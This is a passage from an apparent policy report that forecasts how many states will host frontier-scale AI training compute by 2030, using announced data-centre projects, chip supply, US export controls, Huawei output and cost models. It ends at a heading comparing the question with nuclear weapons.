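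| Last stage reached | Evidence to look for | Suggested weight |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | Press release or government roadmap | 5% |
| Land | Purchase, lease or cleared ground | 10% |
| Permit | Building permit, or air quality permit for generators | 20% |
| Grid connection | Signed and paid agreement, or turbines on site | 40% |
| Finance | Completed loans or investment that cover the phase | 55% |
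| Chip order | Confirmed order and any export licence it needs | 70% |
| Construction | Buildings and cooling equipment in satellite images | 85% |
| Operation | Spinning fans, or the operator's report of capacity in service | 100% |

The weights are judgements, not measured completion rates, and a forecaster should test whether other reasonable values change the result. Some evidence supports giving a paid power connection much more weight than an unpaid request. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report industry insiders' claim that two-thirds of data centres' power requests disappear when developers are asked to pay. Developers often apply in several places for a data centre they intend to build only once.

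Construction doesn't guarantee completion either. Epoch AI includes a planned site in its database only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of being finished, which limits most of its projections to the next two or three years. Even so, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

Abu Dhabi is the clearest case of an advancing site. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. Nineteen months later, the buildings for the first 200 megawatts are finished and in commissioning, so they deserve a weight of about 95%, between the weights for construction and operation. Telecompaper reports that preparations for the next phase are under way. The other 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE have land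 and wealthy backers but less evidence of chip orders, so 55% seems reasonable. The last 4 gigawatts get 5%, because even their location is undecided.

| Part of the Abu Dhabi campus | Announced (MW) | Weight | Discounted (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 | 55% | 440 |
| Later phases | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Total | 5,000 | | 830 |

The discounted total, about 17% of the announced capacity, is an average over possible outcomes and is most useful for estimating the national stock. For a count of states, it is better to ask which phases a given threshold requires. The first two buildings have many times the capacity needed for a 10^26 FLOP run, so the Emirates will almost certainly pass that threshold. Passing 10% of the largest site's capacity in late 2028 would take about 430 megawatts with today's chips, which depends on the next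 phase being built.

The project at **Sines**, on Portugal's coast, is delayed. Portugal chose the site for its gigafactory bid, and The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) lists its undersea cables, deep-water port and power supply as advantages. But the bid has no award yet, and there is no sign of a chip order or construction for the gigafactory. The state would provide up to €200 million for computing time, and EuroHPC JU would match it. The combined sum is less than a tenth of the roughly $6 billion needed for a site with 75,000 B200s. The project has probably reached the land stage, so a forecast should count about 16 of its 160 megawatts.

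EuroHPC JU expects the winners to start operating within 18 months of their selection, which would be the second half of 2028 for a project chosen in early 2027. That is faster than the average in any country in the build-time table. If a gigafactory at Sines took the 24 to 42 months that the United States and Germany need, it would open between early 2029 and late 2030. If the project still lacked permits or power when it won, construction would start later and it might not open until after 2030.

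Portugal is included in the 10^26 count despite the delay, because Nscale's existing site at Sines has about 32,000 H100e. The delay matters for the higher thresholds, which that site is much too small to pass.

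## Judging where the chips will go

A finished building with power has no computing capacity until its chips arrive, and only a few companies can provide them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity for making leading-edge chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that the three memory makers had sold their 2026 output in advance. Demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre production was about three times supply, and some customers were offering double the usual price.

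A shortage like this favours companies that order early and in bulk, most of which are American. It limits how much compute other states can accumulate, but has less effect on how many states can reach a low threshold. A 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days needs 16,000 H100e, or about 6,400 B200s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so 6,400 is about 0.1% of that year's output. Reaching 10% of Colossus 2's capacity takes about 59,000 B200s, or 1% of output. A buyer with the money and, where required, an American export licence can probably find 6,400 chips.

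### American export rules

The United States can control most sales of AI chips, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because its rules extend to foreign products that depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules and issues the licences.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have divided the world into three tiers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained how they worked. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, while China and other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most countries, including the Emirates, Malaysia and Indonesia, were in the middle tier. Exporters could send these countries orders of up to about 1,700 H100e under an exemption, and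 could apply for licences up to a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100e. Bigger projects needed an operator that BIS had approved. Microsoft could have got one approval for all the middle-tier countries, but G42 would have needed a separate one for each.

A cap of 50,000 H100e is three times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs in 90 days, but only a third of the higher threshold, 10% of Colossus 2. The rule would therefore have let many states pass the lower threshold while limiting the largest sites to allied countries or approved operators.

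The caps never constrained anyone. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without the caps, capacity can spread further, because a company can build a site of any size in a country such as Portugal without fitting it under a national limit.

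The Gulf states needed licences even before the Diffusion Rule, because BIS had extended its chip controls to them in 2023. On 10 July 2026, BIS (2026) moved the Emirates to a more trusted group of countries and let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. This helps capacity spread, but only to the Emirates. Saudi Arabia did not get the same exemption, so Humain's plans still depend on licences.

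**H200 sales to China.** In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), BIS considers each application separately, exports of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received, and the sales must not delay American orders. IFP estimated that this could allow up to a million H200s, or about a million H100e, which would add a quarter to China's present stock of roughly 4 million H100e.

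Hardly any of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached China. In July a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Nvidia had stopped all AI chip sales to China by 18 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

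Even large sales of H200s to China would not have added a host state, since China already counts as one. They would have moved capacity from the United States to China and reduced the total, because H200s use memory that could go into faster chips. IFP calculated that for each new H200, American customers lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains.

Each Chinese company was allowed up to 100,000 H200s, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. This condition could have spread capacity to third states, because a company that used its full allowance would have had to place more than 50,000 H100e abroad, over three times the 10^26 threshold.

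**Chinese companies abroad.** A Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by building in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. Renting chips was easier, and in the ChinaTalk discussion the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance and other Chinese companies drove much of the rapid growth in Malaysia.

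A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting too. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed state. BIS defines significant as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many chips could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in 90 days but not one of 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

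The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on to China. Exports for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Oracle could therefore expand the site at Batam, in Indonesia, without a licence. It is less clear whether expanding the site at Nusajaya, in Malaysia, would require one, because DayOne is based in Singapore and the owner of the chips is unknown.

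The November rule favours concentrating chips in the United States and among American operators abroad. It is unlikely to remove Malaysia or Indonesia from a count of host states, since operators that lose Chinese customers can use their chips to serve others. But it could slow the two countries' growth, making them less likely to stay above a relative threshold. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

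### Whether China could supply other states

A state that cannot get American chips might buy Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, so the year's output comes to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

Huawei's most immediate problem is memory. American controls cut off legal supplies of foreign HBM in December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make their own. Epoch AI estimates that 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half will use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest will use foreign HBM from a stockpile that Huawei is likely to exhaust this year. This is why its output could grow so little by 2028 even as Chinese memory production expands.

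| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100e) | Comparison with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% of the same year's output |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% of the same year's output |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | About 11% of the same year's output |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

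Epoch AI considers smuggling on the scale shown in the third row implausible because it would cost over $40 billion. The 2030 figure is a rough calculation based on optimistic assumptions about memory factories.

Other estimates of Chinese production are lower. IFP wrote that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make in 2026, which implies roughly 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total includes chips that use stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory, which may explain part of the gap.

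Even the low estimates would be enough to equip a few states at the 10^26 threshold. The average Huawei chip in 2026 provides about 0.6 H100e, so a state that needed 16,000 H100e would have to buy around 27,000 chips, less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output that year. It would probably need more, because Huawei's software makes the chips harder to use efficiently. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia. If the chips ran at 20% of peak speed instead of 40%, a state would need about 55,000 of them.

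Demand inside China is the better reason to doubt large exports. By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, with over twice the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make that year. Every chip Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese developers. Beijing might accept this for a close partner, particularly one such as Russia that cannot buy American chips legally. If Huawei makes a million H100e in 2028 and exports 5%, the 50,000 H100e could bring three states to the 10^26 threshold. None would come close to 10% of the largest site projected for that year, which is 510,000 H100e. In the optimistic case for 2030, 5% would be 600,000 to 900,000 H100e, enough for one large site or dozens of small ones.

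Chinese chips will probably add a few host states at the lower threshold by 2030 and none at the higher one.

### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Many countries could legally buy chips and have cheap power to run them. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) asks whether energy-rich developing countries could use that power to export computing. He models trade among 85 countries, each of which can buy computing at home or abroad.

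The model first estimates the cost of producing an hour of computing in each country, based on hardware, electricity and the building. Lokshin removes energy subsidies, because a government that sells electricity below cost makes its data centres look more competitive than they are. Hardware accounts for about 90% of the remaining cost, and its price is much the same everywhere. Production costs therefore differ by only 12–20% between countries, despite differences in electricity prices.

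A separate calculation supports this, though it gives a lower share for hardware. Epoch AI prices a gigawatt of IT power at $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the equipment lasts four years and the building fifteen, and that American electricity costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Together, these figures give annual costs of $6.5 billion for hardware, $0.8 billion for the building and a little under $0.8 billion for electricity, so hardware is about 80% of the total.

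The model then adds the cost of selling to another country:

delivered cost = production cost × (1 + cost of delay) × (1 + premium for distrust)

The delay is the time data takes to travel, which the model counts only for inference. The premium is the markup the model adds to the price of computing in a country whose courts, regulators or foreign policy the buyer does not trust. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2.00 in the buyer's own country and $1.76 abroad. A 15% premium raises the effective foreign price to $2.02, so the buyer chooses the domestic chip.

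The model limits how much each country can supply. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers until Lokshin includes the distrust premium, which eliminates nearly all their potential exports to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Financing makes their position worse, because a large American cloud company can raise money far more cheaply than a local firm in a poor country. Lokshin finds that a gap of ten percentage points in financing rates adds about $0.29 to the cost of each GPU-hour. An extra ten per cent a year on a $25,000 H100 is $2,500, or $0.29 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

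Cheap electricity cannot make up for that. The $0.29 is about four times the difference in electricity cost among the twenty cheapest producers. An H100 and its share of the other equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about $0.11 an hour at the American price. Even with free electricity, a company in a developing country would have higher costs than an American company with the cheaper loan.

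Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the model, yet it has only 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. If all 5 megawatts served chips like those in Colossus 2, the chips would provide about 6,000 H100e, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. The developing countries that attract the most investment, Malaysia, India and Brazil, are in the middle of the cost ranking. A low electricity price provides none of the things that investors look for according to IFC (2026), the World Bank's arm for private investment: reliable electricity, good fibre connections, land and permits, access to finance, and predictable rules on data.

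The direction of the model's results is more convincing than the exact numbers. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that he estimated the countries' data centre capacity from several industry sources and partly scored the reliability of their grids himself, and distrust is even harder to quantify.

The model also explains exports, but a state can count as a host without exporting computing. For 16,000 H100s running all year, the financing gap comes to about $41 million. That would ruin a company competing with American clouds, but a government that wanted its own training capacity could pay it.

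### Why companies build abroad anyway

Existing customers also give providers a reason to concentrate their chips. The World Bank estimates that the United States provides 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, and American providers already have the data centres to serve those customers. But foreign investment in data centres exceeded $310 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Lokshin.

Faster access to power explains some of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia but under three in Malaysia. In the Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

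Foreign capital removes much of the disadvantage that Lokshin describes. Google, which has committed $15 billion to India, does not have to borrow at Indian interest rates to invest there. Its customers also deal with a company they already know, which should reduce the premium for distrust. Developing countries are therefore more likely to become hosts through American companies than through their own, which would add host states but few independent operators.

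Demand can matter more than any cost. In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%, while building in the Emirates instead of the United States raises it by 3.5%. Companies may have to build locally to get that revenue, because of response times or rules on where data must stay. Such sites would mostly run inference, but they still add to a state's capacity. A company that serves a large country may well install 16,000 H100e there just for its chatbot users.

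### Armenia as a test case

Armenia has a small economy and few large technology companies, so it is a good test of whether frontier-scale capacity can spread beyond the obvious candidates. Firebird, an American cloud company, is building a data centre near the town of Hrazdan. OC Media reported that its first American export licence covered a $500 million project with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts. In February 2026, during a visit by Vice President Vance, Firebird announced a licence for 41,000 more chips (Nvidia GB300s). Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* put the new target at 50,000 chips in 2026, at a cost of $4 billion.

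The site opened in the summer with 6,144 B200s, about 12% of the 50,000 chips, and 15 megawatts of power, according to The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region’s biggest AI factory*. These figures are consistent, since 6,144 B200s need about 13 megawatts of IT power, which leaves 2 for cooling. Nvidia's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia* gives the current plan as more than 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts by the end of 2027. The planned project is therefore larger than before, but most of it is due later than Firebird said in February.

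The chips already in Armenia provide about 15,400 H100e. They could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 95 days, narrowly missing the 90-day threshold. They narrowly pass the threshold of 1% of Colossus 2, which is 14,750 H100e. Both margins are too small to be confident of either result, so Armenia is best recorded as borderline.

The February announcement also said the project would give Armenia one of the world's five largest AI clusters, and Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry repeated the claim in June in *Armenia as a Global AI Hub* (2026). If a GB300 is about as fast as a B200 in 8-bit arithmetic, the 41,000 licensed chips would bring the total to around 118,000 H100e. Google's site at Waltham Cross in Britain already has slightly more and is far from the top five.

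Local demand cannot explain a project of this size. *Ministry of High-Tech Industry of the Republic of Armenia and Firebird AI* (2026) describes an agreement under which the state will buy $25 million of computing over five years. The first customer Firebird has named is Perplexity, an American AI search company. The Next Web doubts whether enough others will send their work to the Caucasus when they could use cheaper or closer data centres.

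Firebird has avoided the main obstacles in Lokshin's model because it is American. The US government supports the project, the American cloud company CoreWeave has invested in Firebird, and Nvidia intends to. Building quickly also helped. Nvidia says the site went from plan to operation in just over six months. Few small states could arrange all of this for themselves, and Washington could stop the expansion by withdrawing the licence.

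Armenia will probably pass the 10^26 threshold well before 2030, because it needs only a few hundred more B200s and Firebird has a licence for 41,000 chips that are comparable or faster. Armenia is much less likely to reach 10% of the largest site's compute in late 2028. Even if all 70,000 planned chips arrived on time, they would have to average more than seven H100e each, almost three times the speed of a B200.

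## Projecting to 2030 and counting the states

If the world's largest AI site grows to 9 gigawatts by 2030 and companies complete every gigawatt-scale site they have announced, eleven states will have a site with at least 10% of that site's power. If the largest site grows to 35 gigawatts, only three will. In both cases, at least 21 states could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. The main published forecasts project power, chips or regional shares, so a forecaster has to combine them with a list of sites to count states.

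### World totals and regional shares

Europe 2031, the most detailed regional forecast, projects about 373 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide in 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. The United States would have a little under 70% (about 255 gigawatts), China 15% (56), Europe slightly over 5% (21) and the rest of the world 11% (41).

The world total starts from a forecast of 435 gigawatts by 2030, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Europe 2031 assumes slower growth than this forecast. Capacity used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold, and Europe 2031 projects that this will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. The assumed slowdown greatly reduces the total, since five years of 2.2-fold growth from 30 gigawatts would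 produce more than 1,500 gigawatts.

Europe 2031 checks the forecast against how many AI chips the chipmaking machines could produce. It expects about 700 machines to exist by 2031, enough to make 780–870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else. If half their capacity went to AI, the limit would be 390–430 gigawatts, slightly above the forecast.

The regional shares come from different methods and are not equally reliable. For Europe, the forecast adds up existing and announced AI sites of at least 10 megawatts, which total about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031. Europe's share peaks at 8% in 2028. The forecast assumes that companies complete most of what they have announced. An earlier draft of Europe 2031 put the share at 3–5% by the end of the decade. China's 15% share comes from work that the AI Futures Project had not yet published.

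The forecast for the rest of the world relies partly on gigawatt-scale announcements in six countries, which total almost 24 gigawatts. The other 17 gigawatts or so would have to come from smaller sites and unannounced projects. The American share is the remainder, so any error in the other shares changes it. If the rest of the world built only the 24 gigawatts and the total stayed the same, the American share would rise to about 73%.

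Europe 2031 also describes an alternative in which European governments pursue a much more ambitious policy from 2026 and reach 15% of the world total, or about 56 gigawatts. The world total stays the same because chip suppliers already produce close to their maximum, so Europe's extra chips have to come from other regions. The United States loses about nine percentage points and China about one and a half. Most of the extra sites would open in 2030 or 2031. This alternative shows what such a policy might achieve and is not a prediction that Europe will adopt it.

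Energy forecasters expect much less growth. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple over the same period. The research firm Gartner expects more than 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

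These figures are hard to reconcile with Europe 2031. Its growth rate of 1.25 for the last year implies about 300 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI finds that power use at AI data centres typically averages 60–80% of capacity, so 300 gigawatts would consume roughly 1,600–2,100 terawatt-hours a year. That is about twice what the IEA expects for all data centres, including those that don't run AI.

The IEA's figure could easily be too low. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply their consumption by 7.6 instead of three. The IEA's satellite tracking also shows that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for data centres designed specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months. The IEA expects growth to slow because of physical constraints, such as slow grid connections and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that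 it thinks will last at least until the end of 2027. A world total of half Europe 2031's figure would be defensible.

Forecasts for individual regions are scarcer. IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, a summary of the IEA's November 2025 outlook, reports that the agency expected data centres' electricity demand to double by 2030 only in the United States, China and the EU. *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, an investment newsletter by itsericding, forecasts that China will account for more than half of global demand for AI computing by the end of the decade, up from 6% in mid-2025. China could host less capacity than that demand implies, since Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. The newsletter's own growth rates, 150% a year for China and 79% for the world, also don't support the forecast, since they would bring China's share to less than 40% by the end of 2030.

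### Why shares do not give a number of states

A region's share is compatible with almost any number of host states. The most it allows is:

maximum number of host states = regional share × world capacity / capacity required per state

Europe 2031 projects 41 gigawatts in the rest of the world. With a threshold of 0.9 gigawatts, which is 10% of a 9-gigawatt leader's capacity, one state could host all 41 gigawatts, or 45 states could each host just enough to pass. Halving that total would halve the maximum number of states but leave the minimum at one.

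The European data in Europe 2031 is more useful because it names countries. The paper projects that by 2031 France will have 37% of Europe's capacity, or almost 8 gigawatts, and Norway and Germany will have 9% each, or about 1.9 gigawatts. All three countries' total capacity would pass the 0.9-gigawatt threshold. But it projects gigawatt-scale sites only in France and Portugal. The largest sites in Norway, Germany, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Romania would be between 500 megawatts and a gigawatt, so these states would probably fail a test based on single sites.

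Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold also don't show how many states will host the training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, but developers could train 200 models in two states or in thirty.

### How large the leading site could become

A 10% rule also requires an estimate of the largest site in 2030. Pilz and colleagues extended the 2019–2025 trends and projected that the largest site would need 2 gigawatts in June 2028, 5 in June 2029 and 9 in June 2030. The 2030 site would have 2 million chips. Its hardware would cost about $200 billion and its buildings another $90 billion.

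More recent growth gives a much higher figure. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus 2 has about 1.25 gigawatts in December 2026, and the 48 months to December 2030 allow 4.8 doublings:

1.25 × 2^4.8 ≈ 35 gigawatts

This illustrates what the trend implies and is not a forecast, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A 35-gigawatt site would have more capacity than all the world's AI data centres had at the start of 2026, and would exceed New York State's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at about 31 gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $1.3 trillion.

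Construction plans already fall short of the trend. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The trend of doubling every ten months gives about 4 gigawatts by then. From 2.3 gigawatts, the largest site's capacity would have to double every seven or eight months to reach 35 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

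A 9-gigawatt site fits the forecasts of total capacity much better than a 35-gigawatt one. Colossus 2 needs about 1.5–1.9 gigawatts, including cooling. Europe 2031's growth rate implies a world total of about 66 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so Colossus 2 has 2–3% of it. The same share of 300 gigawatts would be about 7–8.5 gigawatts. A 35-gigawatt site would have about 12%, so capacity would have to be far more concentrated in one place than it is now.

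The largest site in 2030 could also be smaller than 9 gigawatts. If no company builds anything larger than Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site will have 2.3 gigawatts. That is unlikely, because companies still have time to start a larger one, but 2.3 gigawatts is a useful lower limit.

### Counting the announced sites

The table below compares the announced gigawatt-scale sites in nine states with these three leaders. There is no firm evidence of construction at most of these sites. Where an announcement says only "gigawatt-scale", as in France, Portugal and Australia, the count assumes 1 gigawatt. The count also includes smaller sites that are large enough to pass. The half-size column assumes that every site outside the United States and China ends up with half its planned capacity. The last column uses each state's national stock at full size, which is the sum of its announced sites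 or, for European states, the figure Europe 2031 gives for 2031. Every row assumes that China passes.

| Threshold in 2030 | Power needed | Largest site, full size | Largest site, half size | National stock, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a 2.3 GW leader | 0.23 GW | 18 | 18 | At least 18 |
| 10% of a 9 GW leader | 0.9 GW | 11 | 6 | At least 13 |
| 10% of a 35 GW leader | 3.5 GW | 3 | 2 | 8 |
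| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | About 0.02 GW | At least 21 | At least 21 | At least 21 |

With a 9-gigawatt leader, the eleven states are the United States, China, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, France, Portugal and Australia. If the sites are built at half their announced size, only the United States, China, the Emirates, India, South Korea and Canada still qualify. The largest sites in Saudi Arabia and Brazil would then have 750 megawatts each, close enough to the threshold that the result depends on whether the announced figures include cooling. The 9-gigawatt figure from Pilz and colleagues includes cooling.

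If the leader has 35 gigawatts, only the United States, China and the Emirates pass. The Emirates passes only if its 5-gigawatt campus stays in one place, and splitting the campus would lower the count to two.

Seven more states qualify with the smallest leader than with the 9-gigawatt one: Malaysia, Britain, Norway, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Romania. The 10^26 threshold adds Indonesia, Japan and Armenia. It requires so little power that the count stays the same if projects are built at half size. A run ten times larger, 10^27 FLOP, would need only about 135 megawatts of chips like those in Colossus 2, and all eighteen states in the first row would have that much. The figure of 21 is a minimum because the lists concentrate on large projects.

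China passes a 10% rule today if the rule is measured in megawatts, since Huawei's Horinger site has 14% of Colossus 2's IT power. It fails if the rule is measured in H100e, because the site has only 7% of the leader's computing capacity, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

A 0.9-gigawatt site in 2030 would take less than 2% of the 56 gigawatts that Europe 2031 projects for China in 2031. If Chinese chips still needed two and a half times as much power for the same computation, China would need a site of about 2.2 gigawatts to have 10% of the computing power of a 9-gigawatt leader, which seems achievable. With a 35-gigawatt leader, it would need a site of almost 9 gigawatts, and counting China as a host becomes doubtful. If China fell short of 10%, every count based on the largest site would fall by one.

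### What changes the count most

The choice of threshold affects the count more than any assumption about construction. With the same buildings, at least 21 states pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while three pass a threshold of 10% of a 35-gigawatt leader. Under the 10% rules, the size of the leader has the largest effect, and the count falls from 18 to three as the leader grows from 2.3 to 35 gigawatts. Building the foreign sites at half size removes at most five states.

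Using the national stock instead of the largest site also changes the count when the leader is very large. With a 35-gigawatt leader, using the national stock adds France, India, South Korea, Canada and, barely, Saudi Arabia. None of them has announced a single site of 3.5 gigawatts.

Half size is a reasonable scenario but may be too generous. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, expects developers to build half of all proposals above 100 megawatts and half of those built to reach their projected capacity, so a quarter of proposals would reach full size.

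A forecaster can use that rate to calculate an expected count. Suppose each announced site has a 25% chance of reaching full size, independently of the others. India, with three sites, then has a 58% chance of completing at least one (1 − 0.75³). South Korea, with two, has a 44% chance, and France has 25%. The Emirates is further along, so the forecaster might give its first gigawatt a 55% chance. Adding these chances for all nine states and counting the United States and China as certain gives about six host states with a 9-gigawatt leader. If every project without evidence of construction has only a 5% chance, the count falls to about three.

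The chances are not independent. A fall in AI investment or a new export rule could stop most of the projects at once, so the true count could easily be two or nine.

Some states also drop out of the count because their projects will be finished too late. One of Saudi Arabia's projects is a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, a new city on the Red Sea. Epoch AI lists it as uncertain and dates it to 2031, though the first 300 megawatts will reportedly open in 2028. The developer signed a $5 billion agreement for the campus, but at Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt, the buildings alone would cost about $18 billion. If only the first phase opens by 2030, the project would qualify if the leader has 2.3 gigawatts but not if it has 9.

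Comparing sites by power also overstates the computing capacity of those that open early, because computing per megawatt rises about 1.4-fold a year. A 1-gigawatt site with chips two years older than the leader's would provide only as much computing as a 0.5-gigawatt site with the leader's chips. On that basis, if the leader had 9 gigawatts, France, Portugal and Australia would all fail to qualify unless they installed chips as new as the leader's.

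Epoch AI's projections for individual sites make it possible to count states at the start of 2028 without relying on bare announcements. In the June 2026 data published with its analysis of the largest sites, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana leads in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100e, which puts the 10% threshold at 370,000. Stargate UAE would have 2 million, and Nscale's site at Sines in Portugal would have reached 470,000 by September 2027. Epoch AI now estimates 584,000 for Nusajaya in Malaysia. Including the United States, that makes four states above the threshold, or five if China has a large enough site.

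Portugal would not keep its place for long, because the threshold is likely to reach 510,000 by the end of 2028. The Emirates could also miss the date if the war or the revised plans delay the later buildings of Stargate UAE.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation has already proved too low. It projected that the leading site would have 500,000 H100e and 600 megawatts of power in June 2026. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had about 760,000 H100e in late May, about 50% more than projected. Its IT power was roughly 676 megawatts, or about 800–1,000 megawatts with cooling. By November, Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e, more than the 1 million projected for June 2027.

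The extrapolation included slower-growing systems owned by governments and universities. Pilz and colleagues noted that company systems alone would have given higher values, because the performance of the leading ones grew 2.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. One year of error is a reason to test the count with a leader of perhaps 12 or 15 gigawatts, though it doesn't show that 9 gigawatts is too low for 2030, since power shortages will get worse as sites grow. At 15 gigawatts the threshold is 1.5 gigawatts, and France, Portugal and Australia drop out even at full size, which leaves eight states.

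Forecasts for individual sites have erred in the opposite direction. Colossus 2, for example, reached a gigawatt months later than Epoch AI had predicted. Individual buildings tend to be delayed, but the record can still rise quickly because another company's site takes the lead.

The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* (2025) has been fairly accurate so far on the number of chips. It projected that the world's stock would grow from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025 and 34 million at the end of September 2026. Estimates based on chip sales are about 20 million and 40 million, so the forecast was slightly low on both dates, but well within the uncertainty of those estimates.

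Its forecast of 435 gigawatts by 2030 has held up less well. Europe 2031, which uses the slower growth from the AI Futures Project's own later work, implies about 300 gigawatts, almost a third less. Nobody can test either figure yet. The revision concerns the slowdown after 2027, and past growth is weak evidence about that. Total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), while sales have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You). Both findings are consistent with a gradual slowdown, but they don't show when growth will fall to 1.25-fold a year.

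### The comparison with nuclear weapons

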